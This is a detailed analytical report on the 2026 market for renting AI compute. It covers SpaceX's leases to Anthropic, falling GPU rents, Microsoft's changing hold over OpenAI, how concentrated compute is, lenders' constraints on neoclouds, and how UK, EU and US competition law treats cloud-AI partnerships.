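Anthropic and Google together provided less than 45 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, although *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that SpaceX made more than half its money by renting compute to them. SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion, or about 52 percent of the total, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That included income from Grok and from Cursor, a coding-software business that SpaceX had acquired. Only Anthropic and the government customer each provided more than 10 percent of SpaceX's revenue, so Google's share was below that.

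The two customers could soon provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue. At full rates they would pay about $4.0 billion a month, or $12.1 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, their payments would make up 56 to 60 percent of the total. Losing Anthropic for one quarter would then cost SpaceX $9.3 billion, minus whatever new tenants paid.

SpaceX could also use the chips itself. In early December Musk said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent compute from other companies to run Grok for its users, so that it could train models on the part of Colossus 2 it had not rented out. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported that he would consider only Nvidia GB300 chips that were already running. SpaceX could therefore save on rent if Anthropic gave back GB300s. It would have less use for older chips, and Udinmwen reported that Musk had sidelined some internal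 projects, including Grok Imagine, as the rental business grew.

### When rents began to fall

Within three weeks of the podcast, SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent, to the $10 to $12 an hour that its large customers already paid. Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. Parekh wrote that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 for about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53.

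At $5 an hour each, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month. That is about 6 percent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic owes SpaceX each month at full delivery, so Anthropic was giving up only a small and ageing part of what it rents. Still, if the report is right, SpaceX had to offer a discount of nearly a quarter to attract tenants for those chips. It would probably have to offer a larger discount to fill a whole site quickly.

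On 24 November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader fall in rental prices for Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, each lost 11 percent of their market value that day. Investors had reason to worry about a glut, because JPMorgan had estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

SemiAnalysis later reported that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips had fallen 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. It did not blame weak demand. For most of 2026, large developers and hyperscalers had locked up almost all new capacity for as long as five years, so few chips were available for shorter periods. By December, more capacity for short leases was on its way from several sources:

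- Nvidia was working with smaller providers to bring more than 600 megawatts into service, mostly for leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX was building up to three gigawatts and planned to offer capacity for short periods.
- New US export rules had left providers looking for new tenants for about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting.

The rental price of a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, had fallen about 9 percent from its November peak but was still 48 percent above its late-August level.

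Musk said that rental prices were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so because he rents out large clusters, but the claim is plausible, since nobody can assemble a large training cluster from scattered small ones.

Cheaper small clusters still help Anthropic, which can use them to answer users' requests. They also weaken SpaceX's bargaining position if it would have to divide a vacant site among small tenants. Anthropic therefore has more bargaining power over the capacity it uses to serve customers than over any it uses for training. At the prices reported by early December, SpaceX had little chance of doubling its rent, though rents could rise again before either company can give notice, and Palihapitiya's political premise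 could still prove right.

### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

OpenAI's hybrid arrangement with Microsoft shows how terms can change when neither side wants to leave. From 2019 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI could not use another without Microsoft's consent. OpenAI therefore had no competing offer to use in negotiating the price.

By March 2025, when OpenAI signed its contract with CoreWeave, Microsoft had only a right of first refusal on new capacity, which is weaker than exclusivity but can still discourage competitors. A rival provider has to find a site, arrange chips and work out a price, and Microsoft can then take the order by matching the offer. Some rivals will expect to lose and so will not bid, or will ask for a higher price. If that raised the developer's next-best price in the tight-market example from $110 million to $130 million, the even-split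 price would rise from $120 million to $130 million.

In practice, Microsoft let other companies win very large orders from OpenAI. Oracle's contract, which as of 2025 was for supply only, with no equity, was reportedly worth about $300 billion. Microsoft may have lacked the capacity, or it may have preferred that other companies take the risk of building so much for one customer. Either way, Microsoft's right restricted OpenAI less than its wording allowed.

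Microsoft gave up the right to block or match OpenAI's next compute order in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Engadget's *OpenAI signs $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon* described easier access to Microsoft's competitors as one of the freedoms OpenAI had negotiated. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The pure supply contract it signed with Amazon a few days later was worth $38 billion, less than a sixth of the Azure commitment.

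By the end of 2025, OpenAI could sign with any cloud provider, but it would have struggled to run ChatGPT without Azure. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue that year, the direct cost of serving its customers, still went to Microsoft, according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarised. Most of the capacity in OpenAI's new contracts was not yet available.

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their cloud terms again in April 2026, after Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Microsoft may have compromised because cutting OpenAI off would have reduced the value of its own stake in the company. The public record doesn't show how much that stake mattered compared with the $250 billion order. But even as a large investor with exclusive rights, Microsoft could not keep those rights once OpenAI needed more compute than one company was ready to supply.

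### Providers that depend on one or two customers

Losing a single developer could badly hurt some providers. The measures in the table differ because the companies publish different figures.

| Provider | Developer and type of deal | How much the provider depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic, pure supply (provisionally) | 34.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Oracle | OpenAI, pure supply as of 2025 | Up to about 45% of a $664 billion backlog |
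| Nscale | Anthropic, pure supply on the reported terms | 43% of the value of its long-term contracts |
| Amazon | Anthropic, hybrid | About 19% of AWS's backlog |

Oracle's share is an upper estimate because it assumes that all of OpenAI's reported $300 billion order was still in the backlog on 31 August 2026. The contract would bring Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, almost as much as its revenue from all customers in its 2026 financial year, which was $67.4 billion. If OpenAI left after Oracle had built the sites, Oracle would need new tenants to replace that revenue.

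Nscale's figures look even more extreme. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Nscale's long-term contracts were worth $103.4 billion, or 3,133 times its 2025 revenue. Agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft made up about 85 percent of that. But only $2.6 billion of the contracts were active at the end of August. Nscale had not yet built most of the capacity, so it had invested relatively little in sites that only those customers would want. It will depend more on them as it builds, and they will depend more on Nscale as they move work onto its machines.

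CoreWeave has more customers to fall back on. Besides a supply contract that gave OpenAI equity in CoreWeave, it has large contracts with Meta and the trading firm Jane Street. The Meta contract alone is worth about four times CoreWeave's revenue in its last full year. But CoreWeave's debt weakens its position. At the 15 percent yield on its unsecured bonds in November 2026, every $10 billion of new borrowing would cost $125 million a month in interest. CoreWeave would owe that interest even if no customer was using the chips, so a developer that knows this can take its time bargaining.

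A provider can lose revenue even when the customer has no right to leave, because a take-or-pay contract doesn't guarantee that the customer will be able to pay. Suppose a developer owes $100 million a month under a firm contract but can pay only $80 million, and another customer would pay $70 million for the same capacity. The provider would do better to accept the $80 million than to end the contract. A developer in serious financial trouble could therefore get a discount that a healthy one could not.

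Shares of several suppliers fell on 8 October 2026 after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. That figure was higher because investors had adjusted it to be comparable with Anthropic's revenue, which includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's does not.

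CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent during the day, Oracle's 6 percent, Broadcom's 5 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. Other news could have contributed, and one day's trading is weak evidence. Still, shares of the companies most closely linked to OpenAI's contracts fell more than those of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone. Their shareholders had reason to care about the lower number, because the average annual payment under OpenAI's Oracle contract is more than $50 billion. OpenAI will need far more revenue, or more money from investors, to pay Oracle in full.

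### Developers' own data centres

A developer with its own data centres can refuse a bad offer from a cloud provider, which can get it a lower price even if it doesn't move. Suppose the developer in the tight-market example could run the same compute at a dedicated site for $90 million a month instead of renting elsewhere for $110 million, and that using the same kind of chip there would halve its switching cost to $30 million. The most it would pay its current provider would fall from $170 million to $120 million a month. The price under an even split would fall by $25 million a month, from $120 million to $95 million.

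Anthropic began signing leases for such sites around the end of September 2026, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. It told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini reported that outside partners will find the land and power, and provide and manage the buildings. Anthropic will lease the compute from those partners for five years for a total of $125.2 billion. That averages $25 billion a year, about two-thirds of what it would pay SpaceX at full delivery.

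Anthropic secures the buildings early and waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". With an ordinary cloud contract, it usually commits to both at once. Waiting gives it some protection against a glut, since it could then buy or lease the chips at lower prices. But it will still depend on partners to run the sites and on its chip suppliers.

Threatening to build its own data centre helps a developer in a negotiation only if the site will be ready by the time it has to leave. Musk says SpaceX can bring a data centre into service in eight or nine months, while competitors usually need two and a half years. He has a reason to exaggerate the difference, but even nine months is three times the notice SpaceX has to give Anthropic.

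OpenAI may have to wait longer for the data centres that SB Energy is building for it in Ohio and Texas. The arrangement is effectively a hybrid of contract and equity, because SB Energy's backer, SoftBank, is also a major investor in OpenAI. SB Energy reported a backlog of about $439 billion in September 2026 but expected to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. It also postponed its stock-market listing because investors valued it at less than the $50 billion it wanted. OpenAI can't use the sites as leverage against Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon until SB Energy has the money to build them.

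Dedicated sites can also commit a developer for longer than a cloud contract does. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, a data-centre company, runs for 20 years, twice as long as its contract with Amazon, and apparently involves no equity. Unless Anthropic can end the lease early or find another tenant, it will pay rent on the building through several generations of chips.

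## Whether the largest contracts leave other developers short of compute

OpenAI and Anthropic can ask several providers to compete for an order. If those two companies have already reserved the chips, a smaller developer may struggle to get any offer, and without one it can't compete at the frontier, however fair the larger developers' contracts are.

Compute can be concentrated in three ways. A few companies may own most of the chips, a few customers may sign most of the large contracts, or only a few developers may have enough compute to train a frontier model. The figures for the three differ widely.

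| What is concentrated | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Five largest hyperscalers' share of AI compute, end of 2025 | 71% |
| Large contracts | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share by value, November 2026 | 89% |
| Use by the two largest buyers | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of operating AI compute, end of 2025 | 15–20% |
| Use by frontier developers | Five best-supplied developers' share of operating AI compute, end of 2025 | Probably under half |

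### What the $1.57 trillion includes

The contract figure comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which uses a tracker of signed compute contracts. By 14 November, OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic $671.5 billion. Microsoft was third among buyers with $70.9 billion, and Meta had signed $65.2 billion. Among suppliers, Oracle and Microsoft had about $300 billion each and Amazon had $248 billion, together 54 percent of the total.

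Anthropic's filings support the tracker's figure of $441.7 billion for the company's non-cancelable contracts. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $280.8 billion. It also has a five-year, $161 billion equipment lease with Broadcom, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*. Together these come to $441.8 billion.

OpenAI's contracts are harder to check because OpenAI has not published a filing of its own. The tracker relies on suppliers' filings and company announcements, which don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. The Information noted that Oracle disclosed more than $300 billion of expected contract revenue without naming the customers, so the figure for OpenAI's largest contract comes from press reports.

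AIStockWire counts headline values, including upper limits, so it counts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX as $120.5 billion, although Anthropic could probably leave after paying at most $21.7 billion. Using the smaller number would cut the total by almost $100 billion, but the two developers' share would still be about 89 percent. If OpenAI could cancel half of the $688 billion, their share would be 86 percent. Using headline values therefore hardly affects the finding that two buyers dominate.

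The tracker leaves out $201 billion of data-centre leases because a tenant may resell the space as cloud compute, and the same money would then be counted twice. Some double counting may remain, since Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and could be supplying some of it to OpenAI.

Roughly half of the $1.57 trillion comes from hybrid arrangements, which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic's with Google and Broadcom. A little under a third is provisionally classed as pure supply, mainly from Oracle, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. A chip that OpenAI has reserved is unavailable to a startup whether or not the provider owns shares in OpenAI.

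Anthropic and OpenAI have a smaller share of the major cloud providers' backlogs, which include ordinary business customers that a tracker of large AI contracts leaves out. The Information found that contracts involving the two developers made up over half of about $2 trillion in backlogs, according to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

Neither measure includes the chips that companies buy for themselves. Google doesn't need a contract to train Gemini in its own data centres, and Meta owns more compute than it rents. The contracts also cover many years of future capacity, much of it not yet built. The 89 percent is therefore a share of large purchases, and the two developers' share of working chips was much smaller.

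### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Ownership therefore became more concentrated even as the number of neoclouds grew.

Epoch AI's ownership data (2026) counts TPUs as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's, even where Anthropic rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately estimates how many chips developers could use, whoever owns them. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many simple calculations per second.

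| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |

The ranges overlap so much that even the developers' ranking is uncertain. OpenAI's figure is the most certain, because OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's rests on an estimate in an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's compute. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to judge how much of the parent company's compute went to frontier models rather than to advertising and other products.

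xAI, the fifth developer and now part of SpaceX, had perhaps 0.6 to 0.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers together had roughly 6 million of the 12 to 16 million then operating. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

At the end of 2025, these five companies already had most of the compute suitable for training the largest models, though others used at least as much compute in total. At least one company in the FTC study wrote internally that only a few players could surpass the best models of the time, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough compute.

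### How fast the two largest buyers are gaining

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's probably grew faster. The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured.

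If both trends continued, the two developers would soon use most of the world's AI compute. In the table, the world total starts at 100 and the two developers' share starts at 20 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range.

| Year | World total | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else | The two developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 260 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2 | 676 | 320 | 356 | 47% |
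| 3 | 1,758 | 1,280 | 478 | 73% |

The two developers would need more compute than existed in the fourth year, so either they would have to grow more slowly or chip makers would have to increase output faster. Epoch AI's own illustration assumes that the world's total compute triples each year, and in it the two developers take about five years to reach 80 percent of that total.

In this projection, everyone else's compute still grows every year, about sixfold in three years. A startup that needs a fixed number of chips could find them more easily. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would grow 64-fold in the same time, so a developer trying to train a competing model would fall further behind.

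In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst of that name, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarised the argument that the two companies will control most usable compute within a few years because they earn more from each chip than other users do and can therefore outbid them. This would happen even if no provider favoured the two companies, and a ban on exclusive contracts would not prevent it. But it depends on their revenue continuing to grow, which slower sales or cheaper competing models could interrupt.

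### Rationing in 2023 and 2024

FTC staff found direct evidence that providers did not have enough chips for everyone. One cloud company wrote that "a few large customers" with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. The company also mentioned "hoarding behavior", although part of that sentence is redacted in the published version.

In 2023 a provider, possibly the same one, wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups. They needed GPUs in bursts, to train or adapt a model before launching a product, and couldn't commit to a long contract. These startups may well have been able to pay the hourly price, but the provider was reserving chips for customers who would pay for years, so a startup couldn't get them even if it offered more per hour.

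Developers reported waiting several months for AI chips on the major clouds in late 2023. One told reporters that it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was still short of AI capacity, and Amazon said that October that almost everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because chips were scarce.

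This is good evidence that large customers and long commitments got priority, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's hybrid arrangements caused the shortage. The staff did not name the "few large customers" and said it was unclear whether the provider could serve startups better by the time they wrote.

### Rents and waiting times since 2025

The cost of renting AI chips fell before rising again. An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. A SemiAnalysis survey used by Epoch AI put the price at $1.30 in August 2025, apparently for three-year rentals, which usually cost less per hour. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew almost tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, so fast growth by one large buyer did not prevent rents from falling. Newer chips also made the H100 less desirable.

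Hourly GPU prices rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Cape Fear Advisors reported that CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent across its GPU types in July.

A developer that could not commit for long paid far more. Cape Fear Advisors collected prices from providers' disclosures up to October 2026:

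| Length of commitment | Annual price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | More than $20 million |
| Five years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Contract length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the contracts also differ in date, chip and the customer's creditworthiness, and providers don't all measure a megawatt in the same way. But the gap is also large for a single chip. In July a GB300 rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4 on a six-year one, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026).

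A one-year contract for 1,000 GB300s costs a startup $59 million. A six-year contract costs $35 million a year but commits the startup to $210 million in total. A company that expects to raise its next round in 18 months can't easily promise that much, and a provider might not believe the promise.

Few neoclouds offered one-year rentals, and some of those asked for up to 100 percent of the price in advance, which could cover the whole cost of the chips. Nishball and colleagues found that startups backed by venture capital were renting fewer GPUs than they needed, or different ones than they wanted, and often accepted start dates far in the future. They did not say how many months the wait was, so it is hard to compare with 2023. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also sells price data and advice to companies that lend to neoclouds.

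Rents fell in November and smaller providers were preparing shorter leases, which may have eased these terms. The relief could be brief, because Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Why providers prefer customers who can commit

Much of a startup's difficulty in getting compute comes from the requirements of the provider's lenders. A neocloud borrows 70 to 80 percent of the cost of its GPUs. In mid-2026, lenders generally wanted a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating to have signed or guaranteed a contract, most often for five years.

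CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its ordinary five-year bonds yielded around 10 percent. In Nishball and colleagues' model of a typical GPU project, raising the interest rate from 5.6 to 10 percent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent. A neocloud that borrows at the higher rate because it serves many startups on short contracts therefore has to charge much more to earn the same profit, even if every startup pays on time.

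Nvidia has started to guarantee neoclouds a minimum income so that they can serve smaller customers. In one example, a neocloud rents out a GPU for $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia has guaranteed $3.68. The neocloud keeps the guaranteed amount and 60 percent of the rest, a total of $5.52, and Nvidia gets the remaining $1.23. If the neocloud finds no customer, Nvidia rents the GPU at the guaranteed price, which should be enough to repay the neocloud's lenders.

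Nvidia's commitments to back AI cloud companies totaled $36 billion in late July 2026. That is about 2 percent of the value of the contracts on AIStockWire's tracker, though it would have been a large sum in any earlier year. Nvidia also has its own reason to want more small customers, because Google and Amazon are replacing its GPUs with their own chips.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute. Nishball and colleagues called finance one of the most significant obstacles to making compute widely available. Both can be right, because lenders are much more willing to finance a site for Anthropic or a hyperscaler than one for a hundred startups.

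Some smaller developers have found capacity. Reflection AI, for example, rents from SpaceX under a contract with an exit clause like Anthropic's, though the clause alone does not show whether this is a pure supply deal. A small developer given 90 days' notice in a tight market might have to pay in advance for replacement capacity or wait months for it.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories, large computing sites with public backing, may give European developers another option. They are due to open in mid-2028, according to *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* (Stan, 2026). If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a site that opens then will have about a seventh of the share of world capacity that a site of the same size would have had in mid-2026. The gigafactories could help European developers adapt and run models, but they will come late for anyone trying to catch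 up at the frontier.

### Whether the contracts take chips or add them

A large contract leaves other developers short only if the developer that signs it takes more compute than the contract adds. For example, if Anthropic rents 100,000 chips that the provider would not otherwise have bought, other customers lose none. If the provider would have bought 70,000 of them anyway and rented them to other customers, those customers lose 70,000. If the contract helps the provider finance a 120,000-chip site that it would not otherwise have built, other customers gain 20,000.

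Whether the largest contracts leave other developers short of compute depends partly on what limits construction at the time. According to Nishball and colleagues, the main constraint was data-centre space in 2025, chip production in early 2026 and finance by mid-2026. When factories can't make more chips, a large order mostly affects who gets them. When chips are available but lenders are reluctant, a long contract from a creditworthy customer can finance capacity that would not otherwise be built.

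The 30 percent rise in rents in early 2026, when chips were the main limit, is consistent with the largest developers taking compute from others. But rents would also have risen if many smaller customers had wanted more compute at once. OpenAI executives said in 2026 that the company's commitments had given it an advantage over competitors, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. This suggests that the executives did not expect rivals to find equivalent capacity easily, though they also have to justify the spending to investors.

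Contracts with neoclouds are the best evidence of added capacity. IREN, a neocloud, is building a site for Microsoft under a pure supply contract. Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt over five years, while the site costs $43 million to $45 million per megawatt to build. IREN borrowed at about 7 percent for this project and at 9 percent for customers with weaker credit. The contract comes close to paying for the whole site, and probably no one would have financed it without Microsoft or a similar customer.

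Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in May 2026, provisionally classed as a pure supply deal, differed because the site already existed. But SpaceX had been using those chips for its own models, so the deal mainly moved compute from one frontier developer to another and left smaller renters no worse off. SpaceX is also expanding Colossus 2, and Anthropic's rent may be helping to pay for the expansion.

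The hyperscalers' contracts fall in between. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could once finance data centres from their own income without waiting for one customer to commit, but that is becoming harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. As they borrow more, a firm contract probably has more influence on whether they build.

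Taken together, the evidence suggests that large contracts displaced other customers when chips were scarce, in 2023 and again in early 2026, and added capacity over longer periods. The developer that signs the contract usually gets most of what it adds. Better data could show how large each effect was:

- **Order dates.** If a provider ordered the chips before the developer signed, they would probably have existed anyway.
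- **Refused requests.** Providers know how many small customers they turned away, for how long a rental and at what price. A rise in refusals just after a large contract started would point to displacement.
- **Idle time.** If large customers leave reserved chips unused while others wait, the contracts reduce the supply without producing anything in return.
- **Chip makers' delivery schedules.** These would reveal whether a large order moved other buyers back in the queue.

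Anthropic reportedly plans to give up about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX in early 2027, which could help show whether its lease kept smaller developers short of compute. If smaller developers quickly rent those chips, that would suggest they had wanted such capacity but could not get it while Anthropic held it. If many of the chips go unrented even at a discount, Anthropic's lease was probably not the obstacle. Other prices will be changing at the same time, so the results should be compared with those for similar chips at providers that lost no large tenant.

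### Whether lower rents would help with a very large cluster

Lower rents for chips help startups adapt an existing model or serve more users, because both jobs can run on a modest number of chips. Training a frontier model, however, usually takes one very large cluster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest sites have therefore been growing faster than the world's total capacity.

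In June 2025 the largest cluster was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, built for Anthropic under their hybrid arrangement, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that much compute at $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent, the low price of August 2025, would cost $3.4 billion a year, or more than $10 billion over three years. If rents fell by a quarter, a developer would still have to commit $7.7 billion over three years. Microsoft and Meta have each held the record since June 2025, and a cluster the size of New Carlisle would now be well below it.

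AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a developer would have to increase its budget about 2.5-fold a year to keep up with the largest site. A one-time drop in compute rental prices would delay the need for a larger budget by a few months.

Money alone may not secure compute, because the record sites that Epoch AI named belong to or serve Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A newcomer would have to wait for a large tenant to leave, or else sign a long contract for its own site, which would require backing from investors or a hyperscaler.

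Developers that accept a smaller cluster can still compete for many customers. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that demand for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, might be surging and that their quality was not far behind. Lower rents help the companies that run these models, because they can spread the work over many small sites. An affordable one-year contract would help them more than access to a site like New Carlisle.

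## Whether competition law reaches a contract without shares

Competition authorities can challenge a compute deal under merger control or conduct rules. Merger control lets them block or undo a deal that gives one company control or influence over another and harms competition. Conduct rules let them challenge a contract, or a dominant company's behaviour, that shuts out competitors. A provider that buys no shares usually falls outside merger control, but conduct rules apply to it as they do to an investor.

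### How far merger control stretches

The United States has the narrowest test. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions of shares or assets, and a provider that only sells compute acquires neither. The European Commission reviews deals that give one company "decisive influence" over another. Under its guidance, a very important long-term supply agreement can help create that influence, but only in exceptional cases and alongside structural links such as shares.

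Even a very large investment may not count as a takeover under EU rules. In 2024 EU regulators saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's hybrid arrangement with OpenAI because it did not amount to one, Fortune (2024) reported. The Commission had been looking at it alongside other agreements between large technology companies and AI developers (Associated Press, 2024).

British law reaches further, because the CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control. The next is de facto control, where the acquirer can decide the policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. A move from one level to a higher one also counts as a merger.

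The deal must also be big enough for the CMA to review. In 2024, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal becomes public. If it finds material influence, it must still decide whether the deal substantially lessens competition.

Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA applied this test to four partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. All four were hybrids.

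### Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024

Mistral, a French developer, agreed to use Microsoft's Azure for some of its computing and to offer its main commercial models there. Microsoft bought €15 million of Mistral's €120 million convertible bond issue. If the bonds converted, Microsoft would own less than 1 percent of Mistral, with no board seat or special vetoes, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024).

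Because the stake was so small, the compute agreement mattered more. The CMA accepted that such an agreement could by itself give the supplier material influence if it made the developer dependent enough for the supplier to sway the developer's policy. The CMA would look for exclusivity that locks the developer in, or terms that limit its freedom, such as restrictions on how it sells its technology.

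The CMA concluded that it had no power to review Microsoft's deal with Mistral because Microsoft had no material influence over the company. Azure made up a "relatively modest proportion" of the compute Mistral had under contract, and Mistral would get most of its compute elsewhere for nearly the whole term. Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its plans, and it also sold models through Amazon's Bedrock.

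### Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It was Anthropic's primary, but not exclusive, cloud provider. It could also consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

The CMA thought that the compute supply, the distribution of Claude through Bedrock and the consultation rights could each help give Amazon material influence over Anthropic. But it could not review the deal, and never decided whether Amazon had that influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent.

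Anthropic has since outgrown that protection. The annual turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but if only 1 percent of Anthropic's $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from Britain, that quarter alone would have exceeded it. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review some deals in which one company alone has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30 to 40 percent of British cloud spending, so they could well qualify.

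### Google and Anthropic, November 2024

Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and notes convertible into more of them. The CMA redacted the percentage. Google also had consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry, according to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

The CMA observed that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its compute supply to avoid depending on a single company. It said that non-exclusivity was "not in itself a bar" to finding material influence, but it found none. The companies' internal documents showed mostly technical contacts, and Anthropic did not need Google's consent for its decisions. The law firm Weil noted how much weight the CMA gave to the non-exclusive supply and distribution terms.

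The legal test concerns what a supplier is able to do, so internal documents, which mainly record what it has done, would show little of its leverage if it had never disagreed with its customer. The amounts have also changed since the 2024 finding. By November 2026 Anthropic owed Google at least $121.6 billion, so the finding is weak evidence about their relationship now.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025

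Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion in the company, but had no right to appoint a director. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) does not state Microsoft's stake as a percentage. Microsoft's 27 percent holding dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. In 2019, the CMA's staff had not thought Microsoft's investment worth investigating, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since then, but it was too late to review that, so the CMA could consider only whether the influence had grown into control.

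The CMA examined compute, investment and intellectual property as possible sources of control. It found that supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on the company. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA redacted most of the examples, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it said Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain by then, since it wanted more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. But its first answer shows why an authority can't rely on a developer to report its own dependence.

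In January 2025, while the CMA's inquiry was still open, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. The CMA cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft when it closed the case six weeks later. It found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, so there was no new merger to review. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

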